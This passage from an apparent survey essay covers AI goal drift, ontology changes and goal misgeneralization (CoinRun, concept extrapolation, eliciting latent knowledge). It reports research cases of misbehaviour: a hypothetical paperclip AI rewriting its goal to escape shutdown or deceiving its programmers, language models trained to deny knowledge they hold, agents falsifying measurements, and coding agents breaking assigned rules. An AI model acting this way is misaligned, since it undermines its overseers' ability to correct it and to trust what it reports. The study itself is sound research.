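An earlier essay, *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (Gillis, 2016), also argues that learning loosens goals. It starts from the observation that people cope remarkably well with changes of worldview. Gillis argues that this is because nobody has a single utility function that is always active. The circuits active when you fetch your morning coffee weigh things differently from those active when you wander around in the evening. A disturbing discovery therefore reaches many slightly different versions of you. Some fail to cope, others find a way to keep caring about things, and the versions then merge. Imagining other people's points of view also helps, because parts of those views stay with you.

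Gillis suggests this may be the only kind of mind that can get through an ontological crisis. If so, any mind capable of original science must be open to value drift. To suddenly become powerful enough to threaten humanity, an AI would have to do original science, such as working out how proteins fold or how human minds operate. A machine rigid enough to want only paperclips couldn't do this, and people would see it coming and could destroy it. This would rule out the classic paperclip maximizer, but Gillis admits it is little comfort, because a dangerous machine would first drift to some other goal, perhaps just as alien, and then consume the universe to pursue it.

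The argument is weakest where it generalises from how people cope to how any mind must cope. AIXI can replace its entire physics while its goal stays fixed, although no computer can run it. A practical machine could do its science in one component and keep its goal in another, much as people use the formulas of physics without changing what they care about. Protein folding has also turned out to be a poor test, because in 2020 the AI company DeepMind largely solved the problem of predicting proteins' structures with AlphaFold, a specialised program that needed neither a new ontology nor values that could drift. Gillis could reply that human scientists supplied the flexible thinking, but the argument would then apply only to machines that do all their science alone. It would also still depend on nobody finding a design that combines flexible beliefs with a fixed goal.

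### Does drift support orthogonality?

The claim that goals scatter as agents learn is distinct from the orthogonality thesis, though it might seem to strengthen the thesis because intelligent agents would end up with many different goals. The table uses an invented example to separate the two claims. Suppose there are eight possible goals, and at each change of ontology an agent has a 10% chance of having its goal replaced. In the first row, the agent draws the replacement at random from all eight goals, including the one it just lost. In the last row, the replacement is always a particular target, which isn't the goal the agent started with. In the middle row, half of the replacements are the target and half are random draws.

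| Source of the new goal | Chance of holding the first goal after 10 changes | After 50 changes | Chance of holding the target after 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all eight | 43% | 13% | 12% |
| Target half the time, random draw otherwise | 39% | 7% | 56% |
| Always the target | 35% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

With random draws, the chance that an agent holds its first goal after n changes is 1/8 + (7/8)·0.9ⁿ, which falls towards 1/8. Under every rule, 99.5% of agents have lost their goal at least once after 50 changes, but the final distribution of goals depends on the rule. Random draws leave agents spread almost evenly over all eight goals, while fixed jumps leave nearly all of them with the same goal. How often goals change therefore doesn't show whether they converge. The middle row is one way to picture obliqueness, since agents tend to move to a favoured goal but don't all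 stay there.

Random drift is consistent with weak orthogonality, as any scattering of goals is, but it adds little support because the example assumed from the start that all eight goals were possible. Under random drift, the goal that designers gave a machine is also almost useless for predicting what it will do after 50 changes.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

The standard reply to worries about goal drift is that an intelligent agent would protect its goal, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires this. In a simplified version of one of its examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and has stopped by the second, when she no longer has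 it. She therefore never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

Critics answered that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one. The philosophers who devised the argument had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure you will lack the means to your goal later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time you lack the means, you no longer have a goal to fail at. Their critics think Marian is irrational regardless of when the failure occurs, because she omits a step that she knows her present goal requires.

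The critics are right about agents that score the future as Everitt and colleagues' formula does. If a blue wall is worth 1 by Marian's present utility function, pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0. But an agent may be able to have a goal without scoring the future that way. One of the paper's authors made a similar concession in the discussion, saying that the argument doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals and that they might preserve them for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

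An agent's goal can also give it a reason to change that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip machine whose programmers are about to switch it off. A promise to care about them wouldn't be credible, because the machine would break it once it had nothing to fear. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and lets them inspect the change. To use invented numbers, suppose the machine would make a million paperclips if it survived unchanged, but has only a 10% chance of surviving. Its expected total is 100,000. If the rewrite guarantees its survival but halves its output, the expected total is 500,000, so the change serves the old goal better.

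A less capable machine might not think of this, and a more capable one might deceive the programmers instead, so the goal the machine ends up with depends on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues count this against strong orthogonality, though they define the term differently from Yudkowsky. In their strong form, almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment, while their weak form requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. A machine with no powerful rivals or overseers has no reason to bargain away its goal, so their examples don't refute the weak form.

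### Measured drift in language-model agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in language model agents by putting four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the model's input, set each model's goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The models then received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal but did not directly order a change. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of the available budget that a model put into stocks matching its assigned goal. A model that put 80% into those stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2.

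The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the model's only goal. In a harder test, the model had to pursue profit for a while as a means and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly after 64 rounds of trading, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Models were more likely to fail to sell the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

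Arike and colleagues also tested what caused the drift. Drift mostly shrank when they replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, so distance from the instruction wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the models' past replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

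Newer models resist the original pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. They then had GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds and let a newer model take over with that history in its input. Several newer models continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. One test changed the goal partway through. In its longest version, most models recognised the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Models recovered better in a second simulation, where they decided the order of patients in an emergency room.

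Drift can also have a direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, then set them 12 programming tasks. In some runs, comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. At first, GPT-5 mini followed a rule that put speed above security, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. It rarely broke the opposite rule. When Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted, it also tended to move towards privacy or security. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. The drift was therefore not random, but the agents didn't all move towards the same goal. Most likely, each moved towards values it had acquired in training, which would make the drift partly a return to an older goal.

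### Why long conversations are indirect evidence

None of these agents underwent an ontology change. A share, a profit and a tonne of carbon meant the same in the last round as in the first, and the models could still have explained the original instruction. Only the text in their context changed. Arike and colleagues point out that they studied only goals given in a prompt, which may behave differently from goals a model acquires in training. A prompted goal is also easy to restore, since a new conversation starts with the instruction and none of the history.

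In these studies, "drift" can even mean the opposite of what it means in the philosophical debate. In one of Menon and colleagues' tests, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers counted this as a failure to adopt the new goal, but an agent guarding its original goal would have behaved the same way.

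The experiments are still relevant to one assumption behind goal preservation, that a capable agent will notice when its conduct departs from its goal and correct it. Models that could name the right goal while holding the wrong stocks didn't do this reliably. Better models and clearer prompts reduced the problem, which suggests that much of it is correctable rather than inherent to intelligence. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) agrees that recent models resist a single instance of pressure, and examines cases where the pressure continues and nobody has specified the goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves the working models unchanged and trains a separate agent to steer them back when they drift. This could keep a model to its goal without relying on the model to preserve it, but the supervising agent would also need to understand the goal.

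A supervisor would also have to tell drift from a sensible change of plan. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls this an open challenge, since an agent might change its priorities because it has received new intelligence or because it has misunderstood what its commanders want, and no standard test separates the two. An ontology change would make the distinction harder to draw. To study this, researchers could adapt the trading simulation so that, halfway through, the agent learns that its "emissions" figures had combined a company's own emissions with those of its suppliers, and that the two will now move in opposite directions. The researchers could then see which one the agent tried to reduce, and whether copies of the same agent made the same choice.

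## CoinRun: extending a goal to situations its training left open

The trading agents in the drift studies had goals written in their prompts, but many trained systems have no written goal. Engineers reward such a system for good results and then have to infer its goal from its behaviour. In 2021, researchers moved one object in the video game CoinRun and found that an agent had been pursuing something other than what they had rewarded.

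### A coin that moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends if the character touches an obstacle or if 1,000 steps pass. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so designers can train an agent on as many different ones as they like.

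In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

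The agent might have been running to the right, or it might have been heading for the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, the researchers made a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. The system also had a second component, a critic, which learned to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The two components had therefore learned different goals, neither of which was the coin.

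### One set of rewards, two goals

The agent could not have learned from its training rewards which goal was right. The table scores three outcomes under each of two possible goals, with 1 for success.

| Position of the coin | What the agent does | "Get the coin" | "Reach the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | Runs to the end | 1 | 1 |
| In the middle | Gets the coin and stops | 1 | 0 |
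| In the middle | Runs past the coin to the end | 0 | 1 |

Every success in training was of the kind in the top row. More training on the same levels would have made the agent better at reaching the end but provided no evidence for one goal over the other. Which goal the agent learned depended on which was easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to tend to learn goals that use simpler features or give more frequent signs of progress. Running right has the second advantage because every step counts as progress, whereas a coin appears only once in a level.

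This resembles an ontology change in one important way. Reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin always coincided in training, just as rest mass and relativistic mass coincided at the speeds Newton could test. Both goals fit the old evidence and differ only in situations it didn't include.

But the agent's world model didn't change. The network had finished learning before the test, and moving the coin to the middle of a level didn't make it a different kind of object. The agent didn't have to translate its goal either, because it had probably been trying to move to the right since training, unnoticed by its designers, and it kept doing so in the test. The result is also compatible with weak orthogonality, since the same skill at jumping over obstacles would help an agent either reach the coin or move to the right.

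Another difference is that the researchers knew they wanted the agent to get the coin. They were less definite about a second experiment, in which they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues call this misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Every target in training was both yellow and a line, so nobody had needed to decide whether colour or shape mattered. That situation is much closer to the case of the machine that maximised mass.

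### More varied training

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing it at random in only 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and reported another remedy. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to find them anywhere.

Later work suggests that 2% isn't always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games in which a simulated mouse could learn either the intended goal or a substitute, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually lay. In two of the games, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until the two goals called for different behavior in about 10% of the levels. In the third, 1% was enough.

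A numerical example shows why. Suppose each piece of cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 per level on average. If training stops once the mouse is within 0.02 of the best possible score, this mouse passes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also study training that searches for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. An adversary that picked only the levels with misplaced cheese would raise the mouse's average loss from 0.01 to 1, so a mouse that ignored the cheese would no longer pass.

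In theory, an agent whose worst regret is within a small margin of the minimum will score within the same margin of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. In practice, the method usually did better than ordinary training but didn't always prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal. One version did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game because it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own attempts. The best version calculated that score exactly and resisted the wrong goal even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished it from the intended one. Designers of real-world systems usually couldn't do that calculation.

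All of these remedies need situations in which the goals lead to different behavior, and a correct reward in those situations. Designers can provide both in CoinRun by moving the coin. But Newton's contemporaries couldn't have trained a machine on bodies moving at half the speed of light, and wouldn't have known how to reward it if they had. An agent that learns a new physics after training needs some way to extend its goal without such examples.

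### Noticing that features have come apart

Stuart Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis set aside the question of how goals refer to things, but he later worked on this problem. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes model splintering as what happens when the features or concepts on which someone built a goal break down. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a paper Armstrong co-wrote, defines concept extrapolation as the ability to extend a concept or goal safely from the context in which it was defined to a more general one.

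Armstrong places all such changes on a continuum. At one end is a repainted car, which is obviously still a car. At the other end are ontology changes, where it may be very unclear what to do. *Concept Extrapolation*, an online collection of his posts, mentions the task of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. The ventilator splintered a human concept in the same way by separating heartbeat from brain function.

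One of his examples illustrates the procedure. An AI gets rewards for pictures of happy people. In training, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on the picture, and every other face has "sad". The AI then becomes able to change the writing, and some pictures now show an unsmiling face labelled "happy". The AI should notice that two features it had treated as one can now vary separately. It should then list the goals that fit its old rewards, which here are smiles and the written word, and either act in a way that is acceptable under both or ask someone which is right.

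Making the list is hard because even simple data fit a huge number of goals. Armstrong considers pictures that show one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could classify the pictures just as well by the upper left curve of one zero, or by any of hundreds of other fragments. New pictures narrow the list even without labels. If a zero starts to appear above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, whereas if the left and right halves of digits start to vary separately, it is between left and right.

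Armstrong thinks an old concept in physics usually has a single real successor, though he allows that physicists may have discarded others. Field's argument about mass suggests that they sometimes did. Armstrong expects multiple successors to be more common outside physics. For example, the everyday idea of heat and cold led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the study of how warmth feels. He also says it is easy to construct artificial cases in which extrapolation fails because there are too many options and a bad choice would be too harmful.

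Armstrong is more hopeful about a machine that has to choose between real things and pictures of them. If its training consists of videos of happy people, "make videos like these" will always fit the data best. But "make people happy" is also a fairly simple explanation of the data for a machine whose world model includes people, and far simpler than one that involves stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers could rule out goals about the videos themselves, a goal about people might be the next candidate. He calls this a strong belief and says he hasn't proved it.

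### Two answers from one network

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) turned a similar procedure into an algorithm for classifying images and text. It gives the example of a network that has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand, and so could be recognising either the animal or the background. The algorithm, DivDis, gives one network two or more output units, called heads. It trains every head to classify the labelled pictures correctly, and trains the heads to give statistically independent answers on new, unlabelled pictures, such as cows on sand.

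It does this by reducing the heads' mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If p(a, b) is the share of new pictures to which the first head answers a and the second answers b, the mutual information is

Σ p(a, b)·ln[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))].

Suppose there are 100 new pictures, 25 for each combination of animal and background. A head that recognises animals and a head that recognises backgrounds agree on 50 of them, and their mutual information is 0. Two heads that both recognise animals agree on all 100, and their mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69. Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite of the first head's answer would disagree on all 100 while using the same feature in reverse. Its mutual information with the first head would also be about 0.69.

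The program then asks a person to label the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. One label can be enough. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on land birds and water birds, using training pictures that always showed each kind against its usual background. DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, while a pair of separately trained networks was 34.8% accurate on its own worst combination. Training several networks therefore isn't enough by itself, since they all tend to learn the same easy feature.

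DivDis did less well on photographs of celebrities, where the misleading feature was a strong but imperfect guide to the correct answer. When the researchers adjusted each method using labels that identified the difficult groups, DivDis scored 55.0% and a rival method called JTT scored 81.1%. Without those labels, DivDis stayed at 55.0% and JTT fell to 40.6%. A system in an unfamiliar situation is unlikely to have such labels.

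### Back to the coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the original game with a method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). Their agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, saving images but receiving no rewards. ACE used these images to produce two candidate goals, one corresponding to reaching the end and the other to getting the coin.

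One version of the agent pursued the average of the two goals. Another version could show a person two images, each typical of success under one of the goals, and the person would pick the coin. This second version then practised for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the chosen goal as the reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
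|---|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The baseline is high because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's small advantage over the baseline probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent, with the coin behind it, kept jumping against the end wall, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin.

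The result is encouraging but weaker than the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", implies. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. None of the four agents had trained with real rewards for moved coins, so it isn't clear how many of those misses came from a lack of skill. The best agent also had some practice on the new kind of level, which the standard agent lacked, though 100,000 steps is very little compared with 200 million. The results can't be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used different scoring. Other researchers couldn't easily repeat the experiment because ACE was a company's proprietary algorithm.

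*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) later set out the general method and tested it on images and language. It addresses a weakness of training heads to give independent answers. Suppose only 10 of the 100 new animal pictures show an unusual combination, and the other 90 are cows on grass and camels on sand in equal numbers. The animal head and the background head should agree on those 90 pictures, which gives them a mutual information of about 0.37. A method that pushed this number towards 0 would make the heads disagree even about ordinary pictures of cows on grass. ACE instead encourages confident but selective disagreement, so the heads can still agree on pictures where the features occur together as before. The paper reports that the resulting candidates correspond to meaningful human concepts in a range of tests where the features had been perfectly correlated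 in training.

Averaging the candidates worked in CoinRun partly because an agent can often get the coin and also move right. Averaging would be less useful to the mass machine, which had to choose between accelerating a body and adding matter to it. An agent in that position has to ask someone or decide for itself.

### How many questions it takes

One answer was enough in CoinRun because there were only two candidate goals. In an invented example with more candidates, a machine that makes diamonds learns that some diamonds contain carbon-14, some are too small to see, and some are grown in a laboratory. It isn't sure which of these kinds to count. Each kind can count or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidate goals. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the candidates, so the machine needs at least three answers to be sure of reducing them to one. If it asked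 about one complete goal at a time, it could need seven.

Even a thousand candidate goals need only about ten well-chosen questions. The more serious risk is that the right goal isn't on the list. Suppose the machine's owner also cares whether the miners were forced to dig up the diamonds, but none of the machine's candidate goals includes this. Three truthful answers will still leave exactly one goal, and the machine will have no sign that anything is missing.

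The candidates come from features that the system has learned to distinguish and that have already varied. ACE found the coin because the coin was visible in the images and its position varied in the new levels. The owner could protect against a missing candidate by adding "none of these" to the possible answers, but would have to recognise from a few examples that something was wrong.

### Questions people can't answer

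A person can see whether an image shows a coin, and programmers could learn enough about neutrons to answer a question about carbon-14. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers a much wider gap in understanding. Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve their interests, and presents the results as a series of memoirs by the humans.

In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the ants' colonies. The ants didn't forbid this because they had no concept of a farm. In other memoirs, the ants give more cautious instructions. Humans who are only allowed to give information can't explain infectious disease to the ants, and a fungus destroys the colonies. Humans who are only allowed to do things that ants would recognise can lead infected ants away from the others,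 but they can't develop a drug.

The last memoir is the closest to concept extrapolation. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The Council has given up asking the ants, and its members disagree about how to interpret the little evidence they have. Conitzer doubts that the question is meaningful, because ants that could understand it would have to be very different from real ants.

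The comparison with ants may be too pessimistic about people, who have learned about neutrons, relativity and brain death, while no explanation could teach an ant what a planet is. Conitzer finds it plausible that language and culture will let people keep extending their understanding, but sees no reason to be confident that it will reach everything important. Conitzer points out that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

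Even if people can learn the new concept, their answer may depend on how they learned it. A machine that teaches its owner a new physics has to choose which examples to start with, and an owner who started with other examples might give a different answer. People who understand the concept may also still disagree, as the arguments about brain death showed.

### Reading answers out of a model

Another approach, called eliciting latent knowledge, leaves people's questions in ordinary words and tries to get the machine to translate its knowledge into those terms. For example, someone might ask "Is the diamond still in the vault?" when the machine understands the vault far better than they do. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the difficulty using a distinction that Paul Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the machine's internal model represents,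 while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they have.

If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing photograph in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there. But designers can train the machine only on cases in which they know the answer, and the two give the same answer when people judge correctly. Training therefore rewards both equally, just as training in CoinRun equally rewarded going to the coin and going to the right-hand wall.

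The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a way round this that doesn't require a full translation. Researchers would find the normal explanation, in the machine's internal workings, for why its predicted camera images show a diamond, then check whether that explanation still applied in each new case. A photograph over the lens would produce the same image for a different reason, so the check would raise an alarm. Armstrong similarly advises noticing when features that used to occur together no longer do. A harmless change, such as a new camera, could also raise an alarm, and someone would then have to decide whether the diamond was still there in the sense that mattered.

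Tampering of this kind is a practical place to start. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* treats it as a special case of eliciting latent knowledge, because a machine that has falsified its measurements has information that its overseers lack. The 2025 paper on ACE reports strong results on detecting such tampering.

Other recent work supports the idea that models often contain knowledge they don't express. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An auditor, itself a language model, guessed the secret better with many of their techniques than with simple baselines. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, without looking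 inside it. The model often then revealed what it had denied.

*MechELK* (2026) works on the model's internal activity instead. A list of numbers, h, represents the model's state at one layer. The method looks for a direction, v, such that adding a multiple of v to h brings out what the model knows. It then replaces h with h + λv and reads the model's new answer. The strength λ has to be large enough to change the answer but small enough not to disrupt the rest of the model's behaviour. The method sets λ by trying different values on questions where the researchers already know what the model knows.

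*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with evaluators that range from poor to good, telling it how reliable each one is, and then asking it, once it is deployed, for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model has never seen an ideal evaluator, so it has to extend that concept beyond its training too.

These methods have made most progress with facts that people can already state. Cywiński and colleagues could tell when an auditor had found the secret because they had put it there. If a machine had to determine whether an object was a diamond under a physics that only it had learned, its designers would have no known answers to compare against, so they couldn't set λ in the usual way. They could choose the translator that did best on the questions they could check, but a human simulator might do equally well on those.
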